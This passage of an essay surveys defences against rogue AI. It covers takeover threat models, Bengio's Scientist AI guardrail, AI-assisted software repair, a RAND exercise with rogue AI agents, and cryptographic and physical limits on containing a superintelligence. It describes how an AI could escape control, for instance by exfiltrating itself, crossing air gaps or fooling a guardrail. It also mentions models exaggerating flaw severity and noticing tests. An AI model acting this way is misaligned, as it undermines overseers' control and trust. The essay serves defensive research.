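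Karnofsky replies that Byrnes assumes there are fairly simple ways to cause mass destruction that only draconian measures could stop. There is little sign of this in history. Capable people have occasionally wanted to cause widespread destruction, even at great cost to themselves, but none has managed it alone. Like Buterin, Karnofsky thinks the prospect of failure could deter an AI. He adds that a few human survivors might be enough to defeat it if aligned AI greatly outnumbered it. The historical evidence is relevant but weak, because none of those people could copy themselves or work at superhuman speed. The argument about survivors concerns human extinction, and a defence that leaves only a few people alive has failed to protect infrastructure.

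Herd worries that an attacker could avoid the defended networks by hiding, building factories with robots, improving itself and returning with a weapon nobody has prepared for. Whoever moves first would then probably win. A commenter objects that if striking first works so well, an aligned AI could also do it and prevent rivals from appearing. Herd agrees that the same abilities would help both sides, but fears that decent people would hesitate longer than ruthless ones.

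Byrnes's second reason is that people will not trust a good AI enough to let it do what defence requires. For example, a defending AI might report an intruder in a national power grid and ask to disconnect half the control centres immediately. If the operators cannot check the report, they may wait, which gives the attacker more time. Byrnes considers a friendly AI that is not corrigible, meaning it does not let people correct it or shut it down. Such an AI could act without waiting for permission, but people could not undo a mistake in its goals.

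Carlsmith's idea of a thousand cuts is a partial reply, because most defensive work consists of small changes that engineers can test, and none of these changes requires giving an AI extraordinary power. This applies much better to preparation than to emergencies. Grid operators could agree in advance on which machines the AI may disconnect, but only for emergencies they have imagined.

The defender also faces constraints that the attacker does not. Byrnes mentions limited resources, and *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) discusses legal constraints. A hostile AI can spread to any server it breaks into and steal money to hire people. A defending AI acts for a person or company that must obey the law and is liable if it does not. If a misaligned AI hides on servers belonging to a firm that refuses to cooperate, the defender may have no right to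 remove it, even if it knows exactly where the AI is.

Obeying the law also has advantages, as otto.barten and Martin point out. The defender may have lawful access to money, staff and communication channels, and may have public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Governments could also relax the rules for AI used in defence, although this might create new dangers. The two authors recommend several imperfect layers of defence, so that one stops what another misses. They warn that this fails if a hostile AI can take over by succeeding in a single area, such as seizing a weapon of mass destruction. They leave open which side has the overall advantage.

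Byrnes sees only a few ways out. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, rely on the friendly AI that cannot be corrected, or build an enormous defence after an AI catastrophe has shown the need for one. He thinks people are unlikely to do any of these. Karnofsky objects that Byrnes assumes aligning an AI takes a lot of extra resources, and that if it took few, it would be much easier to ensure that a large majority of AIs are good. Their overall views differ less than this objection suggests. Byrnes leans pessimistic but sees room for reasonable people to disagree, though he firmly rejects a probability of takeover as low as 1 per cent. Karnofsky thinks catastrophe could happen even if misaligned AIs were heavily outnumbered, but does not expect it.

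### Scientist AI, a defender with no goals

Many of these difficulties arise because the defender is an agent, which might misuse whatever power it receives. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a non-agent system called Scientist AI. It would develop explanations of how the world works and use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. It would have no goals to pursue through its answers. In one proposed use, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an AI agent's planned action will cause harm, and a separate mechanism would block the action if the estimate were too high.

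For example, a power company's maintenance agent might propose updating the control software at 40 substations overnight, and Scientist AI might estimate the chance of a serious power cut at 3 per cent. If the company's limit is 1 per cent, the update does not go ahead. A very simple program can block it, because the program only has to compare two numbers.

The same system could estimate whether strange log entries come from an intruder, which of 500 known flaws an attacker is most likely to use, or what would happen to hospitals if the company disconnected a control centre. This might also ease the problem of trust that Byrnes raises, because operators who would never give an AI agent control of the grid might accept a forecast from a system that gains nothing by misleading them.

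But a guardrail only checks the agents that people connect to it, and a rogue AI will not send its plans to be checked. Scientist AI could help staff recognise the attack, but people or other software would have to disconnect the machines and remove the intruder. If the company lets the forecasts trigger those actions automatically, the combined system acts on its own, and the company must again decide whether to trust it. Having a person approve the actions avoids this problem but slows the response.

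A trusted AI's forecasts of harm could be wrong. An attack may consist of 50 steps that each look harmless, so the AI would need to judge the whole sequence. An attacker who could query a copy of the AI might search for a harmful action that it rates as safe. People must specify what counts as harm, including whether a short power cut is acceptable if it stops an intruder. Bengio's proposal also assumes that developers can train a very capable predictor without giving it hidden goals.

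If they can, such a system would fit comfortably in Carlsmith's sweet spot, because an AI that is not an agent cannot decide to take power, however good its predictions are. But the system would not stop other people from building agents, for the reasons Byrnes lists.

### What the view requires

Developers have to align the defender they actually use, and success with this year's model does not guarantee success with a more capable successor. Karnofsky expects some safety methods to weaken as AI improves. For instance, people would find it harder to judge a debate between two AI systems, and a more advanced model might notice when someone is testing it. He distinguishes between progress that produces more copies of AI at roughly human level and progress that makes each AI more capable. Extra copies of an aligned model raise fewer new alignment problems than a more capable model, which needs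 new evidence that people can trust it. He thinks progress that makes each AI more capable is both more dangerous and more likely, though he finds the likelihood hard to judge.

The aligned AI also needs a lead in time or numbers, and it must use that lead for defence. Karnofsky cites an analysis suggesting that AI could go from roughly human level to far more capable in only months, although AI could do a great deal of work in that time. In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's article, Herd calls such defences a stopgap that might provide months to years of extra safety before a truly superhuman strategist gets around them.

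Finally, the defender needs permission to act, and how much it gets depends on who runs it. As otto.barten and Martin explain, an AI working for a private security company could protect a hospital's own servers but might have few legal options beyond that. A police AI would have wider powers, but only within its own country and only once someone had broken the law. An AI run by an army or a secret service could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. An AI that took over the functions of a state would have the most freedom, but it is unclear whether the public would accept it.

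Permission is hardest to get when the hostile AI has an owner who approves of its actions or denies that it is dangerous. The owner of a malfunctioning AI would probably welcome help, but an owner who wants the AI to take power will refuse it. If that AI could gain control entirely by lawful means, such as persuasion, even a police AI that detected this would have no legal grounds to stop it.

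## The view that human experts working with AI are enough

An engineer who maintains a program already has the authority to change it. A human-AI team, in which AI does part of the defensive work and people decide, review or approve, can therefore avoid many disputes about what a defending AI may do by itself. An AI model might search a power company's software for flaws overnight and propose repairs, and in the morning the company's engineers would install the ones they accept. On this view, people need not trust the AI very much, because they can reject its work. But they need reviewers who can tell good repairs from bad ones, and enough of them to keep up.

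Human experts can supervise an AI that is much better than they are at finding flaws, because they can confirm a flaw by watching a demonstration instead of reading a million lines of code. The view that such teams are enough is most convincing for work that people can check this easily.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

PHP is a free programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The PHP Foundation had known since 2024 about a weakness in how PHP manages memory, but could not work out how an attacker might use it or how to fix it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the Foundation asked for an audit, and Calif, a Californian security firm, began one with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, a Calif researcher found that outsiders could use the weakness to take over a web server without logging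 in.

Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, an engineer who studies security as a hobby, pointed an OpenAI model at code in which he had once found a flaw and asked for others as bad or worse. The model returned a severe one two hours later. Finding the flaw took the most technical skill, and the AI supplied much of it, but Justicz still had to choose where to look.

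The AI then reproduces the flaw by breaking into an isolated test copy, which people can check with little effort. In a search of Linux, the operating system on most servers, OpenAI's agents reported 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Reproduction removed about a quarter of the suspected flaws. It can also remove real flaws if the AI fails to find a way to demonstrate them. And a break-in on a test copy does not prove that an attacker could reach the same flaw in a working hospital network.

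Next, the AI proposes a repair and tests it. It can rerun the original break-in to see whether the repair stops it, and run the program's existing tests to see whether anything else has broken. Both checks are easy, but it is much harder to show that no variation of the attack would work, or that no customer depended on the behaviour the repair removes. PHP's repair required major changes to the core of the language, which is one reason it took so long.

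A person must then judge whether the flaw matters. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists questions best answered by a program's maintainers, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and whether the program's security guarantees cover that kind of attack. He reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined five findings from an Anthropic model and found three false alarms, one ordinary bug, and one real vulnerability.

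Finally, people approve the repair and release it. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of 21 October, PHP's maintainers led this work, and OpenAI and several security firms helped coordinate it. The update adds that another firm, Wiz, had independently found both flaws, so the maintainers could not assume that attackers would remain unaware of them. The repaired versions came out that day, one day early, because somebody had disclosed the problem prematurely.

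Discovery took 12 days, and repair and release took another 71. Website owners then had to install the new version, and those running PHP 8.1 or older will get no official fix. Defenders have to finish all of these steps, while an attacker only has to find a flaw and make a break-in work, the early steps that AI has sped up most.

### How much AI can do without people

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested how far AI could get through this cycle alone. It ended in August 2025 with a final between seven teams. The teams had to build fully autonomous systems that found and repaired flaws in real open-source projects, according to *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the competition. The organisers planted the flaws so they would know the right answers.

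DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the final had 63 flaws planted in 54 million lines of code. Together, the competing systems found 54 of them (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). At the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and repaired 25 per cent. Teams in the final took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

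The average cost per task was about $152, but a task could be less than a complete repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could involve demonstrating a flaw, repairing one, assessing somebody else's report or a combination of these. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws repaired, although several teams often worked on the same one. This is still cheap compared with the largest rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting a single flaw, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

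The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 repairs, all for Java programs. They repaired none of the six flaws in C programs, though C is an older language used for much of the world's operating software. The sample is small, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The more lasting limitation is that the organisers could score planted flaws automatically, whereas the maintainers of a real program have no list of its flaws.

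After the final, DARPA offered the teams $1.4 million in further prizes for working on important real software. It also tracked how the teams dealt with the software's maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Google uses one AI system, Big Sleep, to find software flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them, and people review the work of both. In August 2025, Google announced Big Sleep's first 20 discoveries. It said the AI had found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and a human expert had checked each report before Google sent it. In October 2025, Google DeepMind said that CodeMender had contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers had reviewed every repair before submitting it. These are Google's own figures, and they do not show how many attempts failed.

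### How many flaws people have fixed

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak have applied the same method on a much larger scale. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also used it to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws in them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those the model rated most serious. They judged 91 per cent to be real and 62 per cent to be in the top two grades of severity.

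Few of these flaws had been through the whole cycle. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of repairs for 97, according to figures quoted in a mailing-list message on the security site Openwall (2026). Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) records 5,087 reported and 629 repaired by 2 November. The share repaired had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without a known repair had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

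Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs in May. Most reports were recent, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first reason had weakened by November, when the flaws reported by 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 repairs were to those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them.

Anthropic considers human checking the slowest step. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 flaws Anthropic suspected. It had sent 3,225 flaws to maintainers without that review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. This speeds up reporting but leaves the maintainers to do the checking, and some had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average.

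Outside observers have questioned the figures. About five months into the project, Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 repaired flaws while its detailed public ledger showed only 202. The ledger had been updated in bulk just twice, so delays may explain some of the difference. He also found that Claude exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws graded by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two grades and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity still considers such tools very useful for discovery. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic has not released enough detail for others to judge.

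Organisations that own the code they are repairing have moved much faster. Anthropic reports that its business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a publicly available model, and it attributes the speed to the fact that they were working on their own software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier search that Anthropic carried out with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Claude found 22 flaws in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws when it tested Mythos. Mozilla employs engineers who can change the browser and has an automatic system for sending updates to its users, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may have neither.

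OpenAI tried to relieve the volunteer maintainers through Patch the Planet, the open-source part of Daybreak, in which security engineers check every finding before the maintainers see it and help write the repairs. OpenAI's June announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), acknowledges that its models produce many false alarms, which could add to the maintainers' backlog without this check. Most of the engineers came from Trail of Bits, which finished second in DARPA's final. The engineers worked on 19 projects in the first week and found 51 notable security problems, of which 19 were soon fixed, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Patch the Planet to strengthen open-source software security*. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers had accepted 37 changes, but some added tests or other improvements.

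One maintainer received nine new vulnerabilities in four days and considered the reports better than all the others received that year. The comment appears in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, so it comes from a sympathetic selection. OpenAI reports that human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings from its commercial scanning tool as fixed, and that the tool has automatically marked over 500,000 as fixed. These marks don't independently show that the flaws were real or that the repairs worked.

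In November 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, and published the results of its search for flaws in Linux. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that the AI agents grouped their working break-ins into 948 distinct flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. Each flaw would let someone who could already run programs on a machine take full control of it. The search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw. After ten days and a manual check, the Linux developers had fixed 61.

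The table compares these efforts. Its figures come from the organisations that ran them, in some cases through press reports. DARPA's competition did not require a maintainer to accept a repair for it to count.

| Effort | Date of count | Flaws found or reported | Fixed | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | August 2025 | 54 | 43 | DARPA |
| Glasswing, open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | Openwall |
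| Glasswing, open-source projects | 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | Anthropic |
| Patch the Planet, first week | June 2026 | 51 | 19 | Tech Edition |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Linux | November 2026 | 948 | 61 | Hardwareluxx |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | November 2026 | 81 | Over 60 | Hardwareluxx |

The Firefox result is encouraging because Mozilla fixed most of the flaws quickly. It is also worrying, because Mozilla's engineers had already used several generations of AI models to strengthen the browser. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Firefox engineer who confirms that the new model found serious flaws those models had missed. This supports Carlsmith's point that people must renew the defence with each generation of AI. The people in a team can be much less skilled than the attacker at finding flaws, as long as their AI is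 not far behind.

There are early signs that repair is catching up in at least one place. On 8 November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". But ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* also reports figures from Google's threat researchers showing that the number of flaws people disclosed each month had more than doubled since the start of 2026, and that the number attackers used had risen similarly.

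Nearly all this evidence concerns browsers, operating systems and open-source code. There is much less on the specialised control software that power stations also run. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested an OpenAI model on a mock power plant, giving it almost no instructions. The company's chief AI officer reports that the model found two previously unknown flaws in the engineering software for the devices that protect power lines. This shows that AI can find such flaws, but a power company may have to wait for its supplier to write a fix and then for a safe time to install it.

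### When a person improves on the AI

Adding a human reviewer does not always improve a decision. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's help 69 per cent. People sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

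The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current AI is. In most of them, the AI and the person worked on the same question, with the AI advising and the person deciding. A repair team can instead have the AI test whether it can break into the program and have the maintainer judge whether anybody uses the program that way. Garrity's comparison of severity grades suggests that maintainers still know things that the AI does not.

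In a 2025 field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with AI developed product ideas about as well as two-person teams without it. The result supports giving AI to a small security department, but the experiment did not test whether the AI would have done better alone.

If AI becomes better than maintainers at judging repairs as well as finding flaws, the 2024 results suggest that human review would make the average decision worse. A bank might still keep its reviewers, accepting a few more mistakes in return for a chance to catch sabotage, or because someone has to be responsible for changes to its payments system. It would then have to decide how much speed to give up for that safeguard.

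### Four exercises with a rogue AI

Defenders can take weeks to repair software before an attack, but they must respond to an attack much faster. The RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents gives some idea of what people would need. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seven were current or former senior government officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

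The participants first learned that an attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Without knowing who was responsible, they had to recommend a response, including whether to shut down digital systems and whether to prepare military action. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

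The participants' recommendations depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to deter it from further action, for instance around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They considered it very difficult to do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could undermine the response in the second week.

They also found that they lacked much of what they needed:

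- They could not analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and they expected to need help from the companies that employ most of the experts.
- They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure and no reliable way to shut down selected parts of it.
- They wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and communications that the AI had not compromised.
- They wanted to counterattack but did not know how.

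Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. In every run, some argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences. The exercise does not show whether such defences would have worked, because it tested no tools and began after the attack had succeeded. But most of the gaps participants identified were in preparation and authority, and a more intelligent AI would not by itself have given them a working backup of the water system or an agreement with China.

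### Whether people are too slow

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defence at human scale cannot keep up with AI attackers. An AI agent can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so its operator profits even if most attempts fail. Small, poorly maintained systems that human criminals used to ignore therefore become worth attacking, and they may give access to more important ones. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build attacking agents, confine them to closed test networks, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. They are writing about profit-seeking criminals, but their point about scale would apply equally to a rogue AI.

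The objection is strongest if a person has to approve every action during an attack. Suppose an intruder starts with one machine and doubles the number it controls every five minutes. If the engineer on call takes half an hour to respond, the intruder will control 64 machines by then. If software isolates the first machine within five minutes, the engineer will have only one or two to examine. The engineer does not need to respond faster if someone has authorized the software in advance to isolate machines.

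People can make many decisions in advance. A hospital can list the machines that the software may disconnect, decide who is in charge at night and where to keep offline copies of patient records, and agree to install urgent security updates within a day instead of holding a meeting about each one. The RAND participants identified measures they would want regardless of who was responsible for an attack, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Anthropic recommends basic protections that do not depend on any single fix arriving in time, such as requiring more than a password to log in and keeping detailed records of activity.

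Machines can make other decisions as they arise, provided people can easily reverse them. Software might block a connection, suspend an account or pause an update, and a person could undo the action an hour later. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar check on the company's own security agents, in which a reviewing system examines actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out, and can block those that risk serious damage. If it blocks a harmless action, the team loses some time.

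Whether disconnecting a machine is reversible depends on what the machine does. Disconnecting an office laptop causes little harm, but if the software disconnects a monitor in intensive care, a patient might die before anybody reconnects it. An attacker could also trigger false alarms to make the defence shut down the service it is supposed to protect. The hospital can reduce these risks by limiting how many machines the software may isolate, excluding those that keep patients alive, and having each disconnection expire unless a person renews it.

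Some decisions still need a person, such as wiping the only copy of a system, cutting power to a city, or blaming a foreign government. These decisions take longer, but there are far fewer of them, and automatic containment can give people time to make them. This works only if the attack is noticed. If every step of it looks like ordinary maintenance, as Carlsmith fears could happen with a superintelligence, the software won't isolate anything and nobody will call an engineer.

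Glasswing's figures suggest that the more immediate delay is in the months before an attack, when thousands of reported flaws await repair. More money and staff could shorten the queue. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to support security professionals who protect electricity, water and other critical infrastructure. AI could also do more of the reviewing. OpenAI's newest Daybreak tools already write and test repairs, but engineers still review each one before adding it to the software, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026).

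If companies remove that last review to save time, they will have to trust the AI's judgement, and the human-AI team will come to resemble the trusted superhuman defender. A machine-checked proof could replace some of the reviewer's work without requiring that trust, but only where people can write down exactly what the program must do. Elsewhere, the speed of the defence depends on how quickly people can responsibly approve repairs.

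## The view that mathematical and physical limits can protect systems

Some defences work without anyone reviewing a repair or recognising an attack. If a power company keeps a secret key on paper in a locked safe, an attacker cannot read it over the internet, however intelligent the attacker is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that engineers can use facts like this to build reliable safeguards against a superintelligence, because it must still obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. If they are right, the defender can be far less capable than the attacker, as long as every attack has to get past such a limit.

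Proponents of this view suggest safeguards meant to make an attack take more time, energy or computing power, and to make it more likely that somebody notices. They do not claim that a perfect defence is possible, and they say their hypothesis still needs testing. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed existing proposals for constraining AI from outside. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes Yampolskiy's list of researchers who have studied the ultimate limits on a computer's speed, communication and energy use. Yampolskiy adds that researchers have completely solved checkers, as they have noughts and crosses.

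### Four layers

Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe a defence in the vocabulary of security engineering:

- Primitives are the basic building blocks, which rest on mathematics or physics. A cipher is one, and so is a metal box that blocks radio waves.
- Protocols define how the primitives work together. A protocol might require Alice to number her messages so that Bob can reject a repeated one.
- Practices keep the protocols usable in real life, for instance by settling who may open the safe and what happens when that person is ill.
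- A threat model describes exactly what the attacker can do, such as read every message but not enter the building.

Engineers can only call a system secure against a particular threat model. Such a model is hard to define for a superintelligence if people cannot foresee all its plans, which is the premise of the argument that only a superintelligence can stop another one. Vermeer and Heitzenrater respond by giving an imaginary attacker more and more power and asking which protections still work.

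### Alice, Bob and AIvan

In one example, Alice wants to send Bob a message, and an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Alice might work in a power company's control room and Bob at a substation.

At first, AIvan can find keys that Alice and Bob keep on their computers. They then move the keys to equipment that never connects to a network, so AIvan has to reach the equipment itself.

The equipment may still leak information. Electronic devices give off faint radio signals, and someone nearby with a suitable receiver can sometimes use them to work out what a device is doing. Alice and Bob therefore use Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks these signals.

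AIvan may attack the encryption instead. When two people agree on a key over a network, they usually rely on a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to recover them from the product. A large quantum computer could recover them quickly, so Alice and Bob switch to post-quantum algorithms, which use problems that researchers believe are hard for quantum computers too.

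Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption are hard to solve. SIKE, an encryption algorithm, was still a candidate in the American government's search for post-quantum standards when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Since people could break SIKE, a superintelligence might be able to break algorithms that experts now trust.

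By the last step, AIvan can invent new physics. Alice and Bob fall back on a one-time pad, which is a truly random key as long as the message. They use the key once and then destroy it. The message's secrecy does not depend on any problem being hard to solve.

### Why a one-time pad reveals nothing

Suppose Alice's message is a single bit, where 1 means "open the circuit breaker" and 0 means "leave it closed". She and Bob have tossed a coin in advance and written down the result. Alice sends the bit unchanged if the coin landed heads, and sends the opposite bit if it landed tails.

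AIvan intercepts a 1. Before this, it thought there was an 80 per cent chance the message was 0. The chance that the message is 0 and the coin flip changed it to a 1 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance that the message is 1 and the coin flip left it unchanged is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability that the message is 0 is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), which is still 80 per cent, so AIvan has learned nothing about the message.

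A longer message needs one coin toss for each bit. Call the message m, the key k and the intercepted text c, so that c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ means flipping each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. For any message AIvan can imagine, exactly one key would have produced the text it intercepted. Each key of n random bits has a probability of 1/2^n, so:

P(c | m) = 1/2^n for every m, and therefore P(m | c) = P(m).

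Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that a message encrypted with a one-time pad cannot be deciphered without the key, provided the key is random, secret, at least as long as the message and never reused. However intelligent it was, an AI that tried every key would get every possible message of that length, with no way to tell which one was sent.

The proof fails if Alice and Bob reuse the key, because AIvan can combine the two intercepted texts and the key cancels out: c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union printed some pages of its pads twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read part of its secret traffic. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, which aims to confine a superintelligence with encryption, acknowledges that one-time pads failed in that war despite the proof.

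Secrecy alone would not protect the substation either. AIvan could flip the bit on its way to Bob, who would then open the breaker when Alice wanted it closed. To prevent this, Alice can use a second one-time key to calculate a short tag from the message, and Bob can check the tag. AIvan could still cut the line, but with a well-designed 64-bit tag, the chance of a forgery getting through can be about 1 in 18 billion billion, however much computing power AIvan has.

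Alice and Bob also have to deliver the pad and guard it, so their defence depends on physical protection as well as on Shannon's proof. New physics could not change the proof, but it might provide a way to read the pad through the wall of a safe.

### How much energy it would take to guess a key

Because one-time pads are bulky, most systems use one short key for many messages. A common length is 256 bits, which gives 2^256 possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. An attacker with enough computing power could in principle try them all.

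Landauer's bound gives a minimum for the energy needed to find a 256-bit key by trying every possibility. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If the attacker's computer erases one bit for each key it tries, trying every key takes about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun gives off about 10^34 joules in a year, so the search would need its entire output for nearly 3 × 10^22 years. On average, the attacker would find the key halfway through, which would only halve the energy and time.

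This calculation assumes that the quickest way to find the key is to try every possibility. Nobody has proved this for any cipher that protects long messages with a short key. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science.

Temperature matters much less. A computer as cold as deep space would cut the minimum energy by a factor of about 100.

Quantum computing changes the result far more. Grover's algorithm can search 2^256 keys in roughly 2^128 steps. If each step erased one bit at room temperature, the search would need only about 10^18 joules, around 1 per cent of the world's annual electricity use. Energy would no longer be the barrier, but the search would still take too long because the steps have to run one after another. At a billion steps a second, it would take about 10^22 years, and sharing the work among 100 machines would make it only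 ten times faster.

Landauer's bound sets no minimum energy per step for reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, but physics still limits its speed. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. At that rate, and with one operation per key, a one-kilogram computer would need about 7 × 10^18 years to try every 256-bit key, while one with the mass of the Earth would need less than a minute. Nobody knows how to build either machine, and an AI that could build the larger one would not need a power company's key. The safety of a 256-bit key depends on the cipher having no shortcut and on what the attacker can build, as well as on physical limits.

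Pebblebed, a venture capital firm, thinks that studying computationally hard problems can reveal something about the limits of intelligence. Some people go further and argue that hard problems will keep AI from becoming very powerful. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that this is highly unlikely, partly because even a small advantage in intelligence can achieve a lot. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that the theory of hard problems is mostly about methods that solve every case of a problem. An attacker planning a route through a network needs only one route that works.

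These objections are weaker against cryptography, because the defender can choose a type of problem that seems to be hard in nearly every case. However, the attacker can look for a way in that doesn't require solving it.

### Whether isolation holds

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that Stuxnet has already crossed an air gap, meaning it reached a system with no network connection to the outside world. Stuxnet was malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and investigators believe it got there on a portable drive. The critic finds it implausible that a superintelligence would fail where human attackers have succeeded, and also thinks an AI could defeat Faraday cages and encryption by manipulating the people who use them.

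Vermeer and Heitzenrater could accept the example. The air gap did not stop the attack, but it forced the attackers to prepare carefully and to get something physical into the plant. An AI without a body would need a person or a machine to carry it in. Anyone who relies on an air gap therefore has to control what people bring into the site.

The critic also notes that an attacker may need very little bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass through a connection. If a data centre limited its outgoing traffic to 10,000 bits a second, copying out a 500-gigabyte AI model would take nearly 13 years, but copying out a 256-bit key would take less than a thirtieth of a second. The limit would help keep a large AI system from escaping, but it would not prevent the theft of a key or password.

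Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that limits on computation also apply to the defender. If a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people, it could also tell whether any harmless program ever finishes. Someone could add an instruction to cause harm when the program finishes, then use the checker to see whether the modified program is harmful. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine whether a program finishes for every possible program, so a perfect checker is impossible.

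The proof does not rule out a checker that blocks everything it cannot confirm to be safe. It also does not apply to an air gap, which blocks harmless and harmful messages alike. But a company that wants to let some messages through has to decide which ones, and it cannot expect a general method that never makes a mistake.

The critic's objection about time is harder to answer. The RAND report says that people must evaluate security repeatedly and thoroughly, which could take years, and AI might improve much faster than that. RAND's researchers agree that the work must begin early. Participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise also wanted a detailed response plan ready before a crisis.

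New science could also make the protected systems irrelevant. The critic compares this to inventing the atomic bomb and imagines a superintelligence directing a large object from space at the Earth, which cryptography could not prevent. Vermeer (2025) argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that AI could not easily cause human extinction. Even if he is right, a superintelligence could do enormous damage without killing everyone. The RAND safeguards protect particular systems, so people would need other defences against attacks that avoid those systems.

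### Persuading the people who hold the keys

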